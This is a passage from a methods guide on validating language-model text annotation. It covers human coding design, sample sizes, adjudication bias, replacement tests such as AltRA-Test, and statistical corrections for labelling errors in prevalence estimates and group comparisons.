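*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) recommends using at least two experts in the subject and advises against student assistants and online workers. For this concept, the coders need to be able to distinguish acting on incomplete evidence from acting on proven harm. Lacy and colleagues advise that at least one coder should not have helped write the codebook.

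The coders should also be about equally skilled. Lyberg gives an example from coding causes of death, where one instruction assigned a code and a later one made an exception. Two coders who read only the first instruction could outvote a third who had read both. A US government test found no general tendency for weaker coders to harm better ones in this way, but Lyberg thinks it must sometimes happen. Giving everyone the same training and practice passages reduces the risk.

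Coders need to know the concept but not the hypothesis. If the researcher expects the principle to become more common after a certain year, she shouldn't tell them, and she should remove dates they don't need for labelling. She should also withhold the share of "present" labels she expects, the model's results, and how she chose the sample. A coder who knows that half the passages came from the model's "present" group may expect to find the concept more often. The researcher knows all of this, so ideally she should not be one of the coders.

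### How many passages to code

In a random sample of 400 passages, about 40 will state the principle, though the number could easily be anywhere from 28 to 52 by chance. Suppose it is 40 and the model finds 34 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 34 / 40 = 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.93. If the full set contains 1,000 true cases, the model could have missed between 70 and 290 of them.

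The interval is wide because it depends only on the 40 true cases among the 400 passages. If the model also wrongly marks 18 of the 360 non-cases, its specificity is 0.95, with a much narrower interval of 0.92 to 0.97. The next table shows how the interval for sensitivity shrinks as the sample grows.

| Random passages | True cases expected | 95% interval if the model finds 85% of them |
|---|---|---|
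| 200 | 20 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

Pangakis and colleagues suggest having people code 250 to 1,250 randomly chosen texts, and more for very rare categories. If 1% of texts are true cases, even a sample of 1,250 will include only about 12.

Checking only the passages that the model marked as "present" cannot reveal the cases it missed, because those are all among the passages it marked as "absent". Suppose the model marks 1,300 passages as "present" and 850 of those labels are right. Checking them would show that 65% are right, whether the full set contains 1,000 true cases or 2,000. But the model's sensitivity would be 85% if there were 1,000 true cases and 43% if there were 2,000.

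Oversampling means taking a larger share of a rare group, so the counts have to be weighted before they are used to estimate the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found. Suppose a researcher samples 200 of the 1,300 "present" passages and 200 of the 8,700 "absent" ones, and the coders find 131 true cases in the first group and three in the second. Each "present" passage in the sample represents 6.5 passages in the full set, while each "absent" one represents 43.5. The weighted counts are about 851 cases found and 131 missed, which gives a sensitivity of 87%. Without weighting, the sensitivity would wrongly appear to be 98% (131 of 134).

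This design gives a better estimate of how many "present" labels are right, but not of sensitivity. The weighted estimate depends heavily on those three missed cases, and a fourth would lower it to 83%. To learn more about missed cases, she should oversample "absent" passages likely to contain them, such as those that a second model marked as "present". Suppose the second model marked 500 of the "absent" passages as "present", including 120 of the 150 missed cases. Reading 75 of those 500 would reveal about 18 missed cases, while reading 75 "absent" passages at random would reveal only one or two. She still has to sample the other 8,200, because they will include some cases that both models missed.

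### Errors that disagreements do not reveal

Many projects save time by adjudicating (making a final decision on) only the passages where a person and the model disagree. Suppose the model is wrong on 24 of the 400 passages and one human coder is wrong on 16. If both are wrong on 10 of the same passages, the model alone is wrong on 14 and the coder alone on six. If there are only two possible labels, they disagree on exactly those 20 passages. The 10 shared errors look like correct labels, as they do when two models are compared.

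Even if an adjudicator settled all 20 disagreements correctly, the model would appear to have made 14 errors instead of 24, and its measured accuracy would be 96.5% instead of the true 94%. If the errors were independent, only about one would be shared, so 10 shared errors would suggest that some passages are especially difficult or that the codebook has a gap.

A second blind coder would expose any shared error that she did not also make. The adjudicator can also read some of the passages on which everyone agreed. If 10 of the 380 agreed labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In US tests of occupation coding that Lyberg cites, an expert judged 0.7% to 1.8% of agreed codes to be wrong, though the expert could also have been mistaken.

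Adjudicating only disagreements with the model also favours the model. Each time the adjudicator chooses the model's label, the reference label changes to match it, so the number of matches can rise but never fall. In the example, the model and the coder agree on 380 passages, and correcting the coder's six separate errors raises that number to 386. The researcher should therefore report the result from the locked labels as well as any later revision. To make the review fairer, she can include some agreed passages and show the two labels without saying where they came from.

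### Reducing the cost

Blind re-coding takes longer than approving the model's labels, but most projects have time to do it for a sample. In Schroeder and colleagues' control group, people took just under a minute per quote. At one minute per passage, two people could each code the same 400 passages in less than seven hours. Coding all 10,000 passages twice would take them about 333 hours in total.

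A third coder is needed only for passages where the first two disagree. The 1970 Swedish and US censuses used this method. When there are only two possible labels, it gives the same majority decisions as having three people code everything. If the first two coders disagree on 14 of 400 passages, the researcher needs 814 labels instead of 1,200. The third coder should also work blind, with some undisputed passages mixed in.

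The second coder can also work on only part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. This took 420 labels instead of 640, but most of the reference labels came from one person. If the concept were rare, with only about 10 true cases in 100 passages, the estimate of agreement would be rough.

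The researcher could also start with 200 passages. If the model finds only 9 of the 20 true cases, the interval for its sensitivity is 0.26 to 0.66, and she can stop and revise the codebook without paying for the rest. If the result looks good, she should continue to the planned 400, because stopping early on good results would favour lucky samples. She should also decide, before seeing any results, how accurate the model needs to be.

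Some projects have people re-code only the labels that seem doubtful. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about AI in education, describes systems in which a second model identifies low-confidence labels for people to re-code. This can improve the data, but it misses errors in the labels that seem certain. Pangakis and colleagues ran GPT-4 at least seven times on each text and found that 85.1% of labels never changed. These stable labels were 19.4 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But they probably still contained about two-thirds of all the errors, because there were so many of them and average accuracy across the tasks was 85.5%. A researcher who re-codes the unstable labels therefore also needs to re-code a random sample of the stable ones.

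## Deciding whether the model's labels are good enough

Blind re-coding shows where the model and the human coders disagree, but not which label is right. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the human labels as the standard, and this affects how closely they require a model to match human coders before using its labels.

### Two views of human labels

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported that ChatGPT matched human reference labels more often than crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) did. Pangakis and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers must always validate a model against human labels. They expected this to remain true as models improve, because performance also depends on the prompt, the texts and the difficulty of the concept. Writing for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue that researchers can't assess a model's errors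 without validation data.

Human raters make mistakes too. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compared an AI assistant's codes with codes assigned by people. The assistant's apparent errors rose modestly over the last 20% of the documents, which suggests that the human coders had become tired or started to apply the codes differently. The last documents may also have been harder.

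Who sets the standard also matters. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) had experts discuss and agree on labels for Spanish news articles about local government finances. Language models reproduced those labels better than outsourced coders did. A researcher who had used the outsourced coders as her standard would have counted some of the models' correct answers as mistakes. The survey chapter *AI and Research Methods* concludes that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks, which makes validity more important.

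In March 2025, the political scientists Bisbee and Spirling asked in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* when researchers need to worry about a model's misclassifications, given that new versions keep appearing. By February 2026, the question had changed, and their working paper was titled *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. It offers a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the labelling errors would have to be to change a conclusion.

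For example, suppose the model marks 16% of campaign groups' passages and 12% of governments' passages as "present". If the true share were 10% for both and the model's sensitivity were the same, a false-positive rate 4.4 percentage points higher for the campaign groups would produce the whole gap. The researcher can judge whether a difference that large is plausible, even if she doesn't fully trust any set of labels.

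### Fourteen studies re-coded by people and models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean make the most detailed case for treating people and models alike. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 political science studies, and drew 100 texts at random from each study. Thirteen models and the three researchers, who are doctoral students, labelled the texts using the same written codebook. The researchers did not discuss the texts.

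Agreement among the human raters ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. The models' agreement with them followed the same pattern.

| Studies | Average alpha among the three people | Alpha between models and people, excluding the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

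The models also tended to match people's labels less often on texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person's label at a time and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the label set aside 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when they did not. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

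The team also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. Half were the texts the models had agreed on most, and half were the texts they had agreed on least. The crowd workers disagreed more on the low-agreement texts, but they agreed with the three researchers less than the models did.

A clearer codebook helped both human coders and models. The team added sharper definitions, exclusions and rules for mixed cases to one of the least reliable concepts, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders, though two small models did worse than before.

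The three people had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again, so some of their improvement could have come from a shared understanding that was not in the codebook. The models had only the written rules, so their improvement is better evidence that the codebook had become clearer.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence. They recommend having people review texts that the models label differently, improving the codebook, and reporting results as a range that allows for the remaining ambiguity.

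### Shared difficulty or shared error

Matching these three people was a fairly easy test. They had no training or practice round, and the team acknowledges that trained coders would probably have agreed with each other more. When alpha among people is only 0.28, a model can match them without being reliable.

A sample of 100 texts is also small for a rare concept. If two coders each mark five texts as "present" and agree on only two of them, kappa is 0.37. If one coder changes a single label so that they agree on three, kappa rises to 0.52. In some checks of coder quality, coders' labels did not differ systematically more from those of the original coders or subject experts than from one another's.

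The bigger question is whether disagreement on the same texts shows that the texts are ambiguous. When three people choose between two labels, any disagreement is a two-to-one split. The 65% to 66% figures therefore mean that the models sided with the human majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided people, and with the minority on the rest.

The models agreed with each other more than the people did on these texts. The chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed was about 0.25, roughly what a split of 11 models to two would give. A two-to-one split, like the people's, gives 0.44. The models therefore often agreed on a text that people disagreed about. Their shared reading might be right or a shared error. A researcher who sends people only the texts on which models disagree would miss many of these cases.

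The comparison also cannot reveal errors that people and models share. If they all followed a codebook that mistakenly said "invokes" instead of "asserts", the study would count the texts they mislabelled as clear cases. The study's findings are good evidence against treating every disagreement as a model error, but they do not show that agreed labels are correct.

### Fourteen studies with changed conclusions

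Another replication, covering 14 political science studies, had much less favourable results. Eddie Yang (2025), who worked with Wang, Zhou and Xu, summarised it in a Bluesky thread. The models agreed poorly with the studies' original labels and only moderately with one another. When the team repeated the original analyses with the models' labels, the estimates varied widely and often changed the studies' conclusions.

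A reader's notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, report that fifteen models produced over 300 million labels. The models' alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 with the original labels and from 0.16 to 0.69 with one another. Conclusions changed in 37% of cases. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, defines a change as a different sign or a different verdict on statistical significance, so an estimate that crossed the significance threshold would count even if its value had hardly changed.

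Some changes are much larger. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) re-analysed a study of how Russian news attributes economic events to officials. The original study found that the coverage was more likely to attribute good news than bad news to Russian officials, by about 0.24 in predicted probability. Some models' labels reproduced a positive effect, but others did not. Gpt-oss-120B and Gemma-3-27B gave estimates with opposite signs and labelled 50% of the news fragments differently. A researcher who had used only one of them would not have known that her result depended on the choice of model.

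### Research assistants as the comparison

*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) sets two conditions for replacing research assistants with models. First, the models' labels should differ from the assistants' labels no more than two separate human codings differ from each other. Second, both sets of labels should lead to the same conclusions about how people behaved.

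The team tested this on messages from three published experiments on promises, leadership and bargaining. Three new assistants coded each set. Three models coded it five times each, and the team took the majority label. The average kappa was 0.75 between the models and the new assistants, and 0.68 between the new assistants and the original coders. The main conclusions of all three papers also held with the models' labels.

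The first comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had the same instructions as the new assistants, while the original coders had different ones. The models also made large errors on some categories, even though the averages were close. On average, the models marked a category as present in 17.6% of messages or conversations and the assistants in 16.9%. But for one bargaining category, the models' figure was 20.5% and the assistants' was 40.0%. For one category in the leadership experiment, the models' figure was 45.4% and the assistants' was 19.4%.

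One cause was that groups of players had developed shorthand that the assistants understood but the models misread. Explaining the shorthand in the prompt fixed the worst category, and the models' labels then reproduced all the original results. The team therefore recommends having assistants code part of the data to find such problems.

Baranski and colleagues also use a simulation to show why the second condition is necessary. Suppose two assistants each match the truth 90% of the time and make independent errors. They match each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose a model imitates the first assistant and also matches her 82% of the time. It appears as good as the second assistant, but it matches the truth only 75.6% of the time (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1), because it adds its own errors to hers.

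The difference affects the results. In the simulation, a message that truly belonged to a category made the recipient 15 percentage points more likely to act. The typical estimate of this effect was 11.8 points with the assistant's labels and 7.6 with the model's. Of the simulated datasets that met the first condition, 36% failed the second.

This is an extreme case, because a model that never sees the assistant's labels can't copy her random slips. But it can share mistakes that come from the instructions or from a common way of reading, and comparing its labels with hers wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

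### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The two political science replications differ more in the benchmark they use than in their numbers. An alpha of 0.4 between a model and human coders is far below the customary 0.8, so by that standard the model is unreliable. But if the coders' alpha with one another is 0.28, the model appears to be as reliable as they are. Both can be true, and together they suggest that neither the model nor the coders measured the concept well.

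The reference labels also differed. Some of Yang's original labels came from older machine-learning systems, not directly from people, and the original human coders may have had training or background information that the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues gave the human coders and the models the same written codebook. Their design better tests whether models apply written rules as people do, while Yang's is closer to the problem of replacing an established coding process. The studies also used different models, and the later one included several released in 2026.

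Finally, agreement on labels is a different test from agreement on conclusions. The 37% figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of conclusions would change when a second human team re-coded the same texts. Baranski and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but for only three experiments. A good model seems able to replace an ordinary coder in many cases, but either may be too inaccurate for a particular study.

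### The Alternative Annotator Test

Some researchers want a formal test of whether a model can replace a human coder. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one coder. For each item, calculate the share of the other coders who gave the same label as she did, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
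2. Count how often her share is at least as high as the model's, and how often the model's is at least as high as hers. These two rates are called advantage probabilities.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from her rate, because human labels cost more. Use a t-test to check whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every coder, and adjust for having run several tests.
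5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

With three coders and two labels, a coder beats the model only when all three coders disagree with it, and loses only when the model and the other two coders all disagree with her. Every other pattern is a tie.

Suppose three people label 100 passages about the precautionary principle, and ε is 0.1. The model is the only dissenter on eight passages, so its advantage probability is 0.92 in each comparison. Coder A is the only dissenter on seven passages, B on nine and C on two.

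| Coder set aside | Coder's advantage probability | Model's advantage probability | p-value with ε = 0.1 | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.011 | Yes |
| B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.005 | Yes |
| C | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.10 | No |

The first two results remain significant after adjustment for multiple tests, so the model wins two of the three comparisons and passes. The model is clearly worse than C but comparable with A and B once the margin allows for the cost of human work.

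A rare concept can make this test far too easy to pass. Suppose each of the three coders marks ten of the 100 passages as "present": five that all three mark, two that one other coder also marks, and three that nobody else marks. A model that labels everything "absent" is alone on five passages, while each coder is alone on three. With ε at 0.1, the model wins against all three coders even though it finds no cases. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, which the researcher would need here.

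### AltRA-Test

The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but the labels can come from different people.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, with replacement, and takes three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The model passes if the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a margin:

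margin = c × (1 − human alpha)

This is the formula for three labels per item. The default value of c is 0.1, which allows disagreement to increase by at most a tenth. "Reliably" means that at least 95% of the random samples give a result within the margin.

The model that labels everything "absent" fails this test. Alpha among the three coders in that example is 0.56, so the margin is 0.044 and the mixed labels pass only if their alpha is above about 0.51. Replacing one label per passage with "absent" lowers alpha to about 0.25, because agreement on the common label adds little to alpha.

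Omar and colleagues tried the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with one standard prompting method, and in 95 when each could use the best of several methods. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset. In one image dataset with trusted answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

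About 100 items were often enough, but tasks with only two labels need more. The team advises against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model can then pass without capturing anything useful. In simulations, even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

A model can also pass overall while failing for some groups of people. In a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the test combined all the raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. This matters most when the researcher wants to represent different opinions rather than measure a concept with one definition.

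Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the human coders. A pass is evidence that the model could replace one of those coders, but that coder's labels may also be wrong. Calderon and colleagues' claim that researchers can confidently rely on a model's labels after it passes is therefore too strong.

### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* that a model's agreement with people shows reliability but does not establish validity. A model may reach the right label through a shortcut, such as relying on a word that often appears with the concept. The label is then correct only as long as the word and the concept appear together.

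One of Pita's examples is a study by Ashwin and colleagues, in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. Such errors could make groups appear to differ in ways their interviews did not. A smaller model trained on the human labels had this problem with only one code. However, the best language model's average F1 was just 0.41, so an ordinary comparison with human labels would already have revealed a problem.

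Matz and colleagues' study of speed dating is closer to the case Pita is worried about. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and judged whether the daters were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. This was a prediction task with weak correlations throughout, but it shows how people and a model can make the same mistake.

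Pita proposes breaking a concept into parts, asking the model about each part separately, and requiring a quotation from the text to support each answer. A written rule then combines the answers. For the precautionary principle, the questions could be:

- Does the passage describe a serious possible harm?
- Does it treat the evidence for that harm as incomplete?
- Does it call for action to prevent the harm?
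- Does the author personally endorse that call?

The rule would label a passage "present" only if all four answers were yes. If the model marked a minister's critic as a supporter of the principle, the researcher could see that the fourth answer was wrong and check the quotation.

This makes errors easier to find, but Pita only outlines the method and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. A model might use a shortcut for one of the smaller questions or choose a quotation that fits an answer it had already reached. Pita also suggests fitting the combining rule to human labels and checking whether the weights make theoretical sense. For this concept, requiring four yeses is safer because that rule follows from the definition and can't be affected by the coders' mistakes.

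### A decision rule for the 10,000 passages

Suppose the researcher's two blind coders agreed on the 400 random passages with a kappa of 0.81. The model found 34 of the 40 true cases and wrongly marked 18 other passages, so its kappa with the reference labels is 0.71. She can now ask four questions.

**Do the labels fit the concept?** She should ask an expert who did not write the codebook to read some passages that the coders and the model all marked as "present", and some that reject the principle or attribute it to someone else. If the coders and the model have all made the same mistake, she needs to correct the codebook and start again, even if their agreement is high.

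**Do the coders agree with each other?** If kappa is below about 0.67, she should improve the codebook before judging the model. Her coders' kappa is 0.81, so she can continue.

**Which disagreements count against the model?** The model's labels differ from the reference labels on 24 passages. She should count a difference as an error if both coders independently chose the reference label, unless the expert finds a problem. The coders disagreed with each other on 14 passages. If eight of the model's 24 differences are among those 14, its error rate is 6% (24 of 400) with the disputed passages and 4.1% (16 of 386) without them. She should report both rates.

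**Can the model replace a coder?** To use AltRA-Test, she needs a third person to label all 400 passages. If human alpha is 0.81, alpha for the mixed labels can be only about 0.02 lower for the model to pass. A model whose agreement with each coder is around 0.71 would lower the average to about 0.74, so it would fail. She then couldn't treat it as interchangeable with her coders, but its labels may still be useful for some purposes.

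| Purpose | Are these labels good enough? |
|---|---|
| Quoting or studying the passages marked "present" | No. In the full set, only about 850 of 1,300 would be right. People should read all 1,300, which would take about 22 hours at a minute each. |
| Estimating how common the principle is | Yes, if she corrects the estimate using the blind sample. The uncorrected share is 13%, although the true share is 10%. |
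| Comparing campaign groups with governments | Not yet. Forty true cases are too few to show whether the model makes similar errors in both groups, so she needs more blind labels from each. |
| Deciding whether the concept is sound | No. People and models can apply a poorly conceived category consistently. |

If she had not decided in advance how much error was acceptable, she might now settle for a 35% error rate among the "present" labels because she already has them.

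## Correcting the final results for labelling errors

The model marks 13% of the 10,000 passages as "present", but only 10% state the precautionary principle. The researcher can correct this if she knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, which her blind sample put at 0.85 and 0.95. At those rates, the model finds 850 of the 1,000 true cases and wrongly marks 450 of the other 9,000 passages. The reported share, q, depends on the true share, p:

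q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With her figures, p = (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. The interval for specificity was 0.92 to 0.97, which gives a corrected share of 6.5% at the lower end and 12.2% at the upper end. The interval for sensitivity was much wider, 0.71 to 0.93, but the corrected share varies less across it, from 12.1% to 9.1%. When a concept is rare, a small error in specificity has a large effect because it applies to the many passages that don't contain the concept.

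### A false gap between two groups

Suppose governments wrote 5,000 of the passages and campaign groups wrote the other 5,000, and 10% of each group's passages state the principle. The model's sensitivity is 0.85 for both groups. Its specificity is 0.95 for governments but 0.90 for campaign groups, perhaps because campaigners more often discuss the principle without asserting it.

| | Governments | Campaign groups |
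|---|---|---|
| True cases the model finds | 425 | 425 |
| Other passages it wrongly marks | 225 | 450 |
| Share marked "present" | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The model's labels show a gap of 4.5 percentage points where none exists. Its standard error is only 0.72 points, so a significance test would give a p-value below one in a billion. The test accounts for chance in the choice of passages but not for labelling errors, so collecting more passages would make the false result look even more certain.

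Correcting both groups with the same rates widens the gap between them. With the average specificity of 0.925, the formula gives 7.1% for governments and 12.9% for campaign groups, a gap of 5.8 points. With separate rates, it gives 10% for both. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) therefore advises researchers who plan to compare subgroups to stratify their human-labelled sample by subgroup.

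Errors can also shrink a real difference. If the true shares were 10% and 15%, and the model had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for both groups, its labels would give shares of 13% and 17%. The gap falls from 5 points to 4 because, when error rates are equal, the true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here.

*Benchmark Illusion* gives the general condition for a regression on model labels to be unbiased: the errors must average zero for every combination of values of the variables in the analysis. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. The bias is limited in a comparison of two equal groups, but it can still be large. At 95% accuracy, 10,000 labels contain 500 errors, and if all of them were false "present" labels in one group, they would create a gap of 10 percentage points.

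### How often errors change a study's conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens with real research data. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, party manifestos, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

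The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the comparisons grouped the texts by information that came with the data, such as the author's party or gender. The rest grouped them by keyword, by length or at random. For each hypothesis, the team ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, and checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

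| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall rate of wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Random labels rarely produced false positives, which suggests that most of the models' false positives came from errors that differed between groups, as in the false gap above. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated size of the effect was off by 41% on average.

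The rate varied widely between tasks. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for recognising humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Passing the Alternative Annotator Test also did not guarantee the right conclusion in the five tasks where Baumann and colleagues could apply it.

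Some of these "wrong conclusions" are less serious than they sound. If the p-value was 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's, the study counted a false positive, even though the two estimates might be nearly the same. When GPT-4o's labels led to a different conclusion, the resulting estimate differed significantly from the one based on human labels in 61% of cases. In the other 39%, the difference could have been noise. The study also treated the human labels as free of error after removing texts on which coders disagreed. The models it tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

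The same data show how easily someone could produce a chosen result on purpose. The table gives the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt produced the desired false result.

| Desired false result | Any of the 18 models | Seven best models only |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where there is none | 94% | 70% |
| No difference where there is one | 98% | 68% |
| A difference in the opposite direction | 68% | 20% |

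The paper's phrase "handful of prompt paraphrases" understates the number of possible attempts, since five prompts and 18 models make 90 combinations, and five prompts with the seven best models make 35. Even 35 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 83% of the time. Running 35 combinations would take very little work, and a reader who saw only the chosen one could not tell that others had been tried. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model, prompt and settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. Adding a second prompt gives little protection, because requiring the same false difference from two prompts with one of the best models lowered the success rate only from 70% to 59%.

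### Prediction and measurement need different safeguards

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish between using a model to predict an outcome and using it to measure something in a text. For prediction, there must be no training leakage, which is the overlap with the training data described earlier.

To look for leakage, they gave GPT-4o the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It correctly predicted the outcome for 91.2% of bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. They attribute this accuracy to the model's training data, but the accuracy alone is weak evidence of leakage. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right slightly more often.

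Their other test is more convincing. Given only the first half of a description, GPT-4o completed 344 of the 10,000 exactly. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction reduced this only to 330. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised exact completions from 60 to 73. They recommend choosing texts that the model cannot have seen, for example by using an open-weight model and only documents published after its release. A random sample from a fixed collection also meets their condition, if the researcher draws conclusions only about that collection.

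Measurement requires a validation sample, a set of texts that people have also labelled. Ludwig and colleagues define the right label as the one the researcher would choose if she had time to measure every text properly, usually by careful reading. Using the model's labels directly is safe for every analysis only if they would match the right label on every text, and she can't know this without checking. In their examples from finance and politics, switching the model or prompt changed the size, significance and even the direction of the estimates.

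The researcher with 10,000 passages is measuring, so she needs the validation sample. The sample also protects her estimates from errors that arise when the model recalls its training data. If the model marks a passage "present" because it recognises Greenpeace, the human coders will mark it "absent", and the correction will account for the difference like any other error.

### Deriving the correction

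Her 400 blind labels show that the model missed 6 cases and wrongly marked 18 passages. She could replace just those 24 labels, but the count would fall only from 1,300 to 1,288, or 12.9% of all passages, because the mistakes in the other 9,600 would remain.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses each human label to represent the passages that nobody checked. In its simplest form, the correction is:

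corrected label = model label + (sampled / sampling probability) × (human label − model label)

"Present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0. "Sampled" is 1 if people coded the passage and 0 if they did not. With 400 of 10,000 passages sampled at random, the sampling probability is 0.04, so each difference is multiplied by 25.

| Passage | Corrected label |
|---|---|
| Not in the sample | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
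| In the sample, model and people agree | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
| In the sample, model missed a case | 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25 |
| In the sample, model wrongly marked it | 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24 |

A label of 25 or −24 means nothing for a single passage, so she should use these numbers only in totals, averages and regressions. The total is 1,300 + 25 × (6 − 18) = 1,000, which is 10% of the passages.

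To see why this works with a biased model, take one passage with model label m, human label h and sampling probability π. If the passage is in the sample, its corrected label is m + (h − m) / π. Otherwise, it is m. The average over all the samples she might have drawn is:

π × [m + (h − m) / π] + (1 − π) × m = h

The model's labels cancel out on average in the correction, so their quality mainly affects precision, as Wang and Li (2026) explain in *Beyond Hard Labels*. A bad model makes the estimate vary more from one sample to another but does not shift its average.

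The proof requires every passage to have a known chance of selection above zero, so coding only the passages that seem doubtful would not work. It also requires that the model have no advantage on the sampled passages, as it would if the researcher had revised her prompt to fit them.

The correction also removes the false gap. Suppose she samples 200 passages from each group and the errors appear at their expected rates. Among the governments' passages, the model misses 3 cases and wrongly marks 9 others, so the corrected total is 650 + 25 × (3 − 9) = 500. Among the campaign groups' passages, it misses 3 and wrongly marks 18, which gives 875 + 25 × (3 − 18) = 500. Both corrected shares are 10%, and she does not have to assume that the model makes the same errors in both groups.

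Prediction-powered inference, also from 2023, uses the same idea. It takes the AI model's average over all the texts and adds the average of the human label minus the AI label in the sample, here 13% − 3% = 10%. This is the same as the correction above when every passage has the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning usually also trains a small statistical model to predict the human label from the AI label and other information about the text. That prediction replaces the AI label in the formula. Fang and colleagues point researchers to ready-made software, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

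A correction can change which group has the highest rate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used a model judge to estimate how often other models reached correct answers to science problems through shortcuts. Experts labelled 300 solutions blind, about 100 in each subject. For the three strongest models, the correction raised the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The estimate for chemistry had been far lower than for mathematics, but after the correction the two were about equal.

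### How much the model's labels add

The 400 human labels already give an unbiased estimate, but the model's labels are still worth keeping because they can make it more precise. How much they help depends on how closely they follow the human ones.

| Method | Margin of error on the 10% estimate | Human labels needed for the same margin without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±2.9 points | 400 |
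| Simple correction | ±2.4 points | about 610 |
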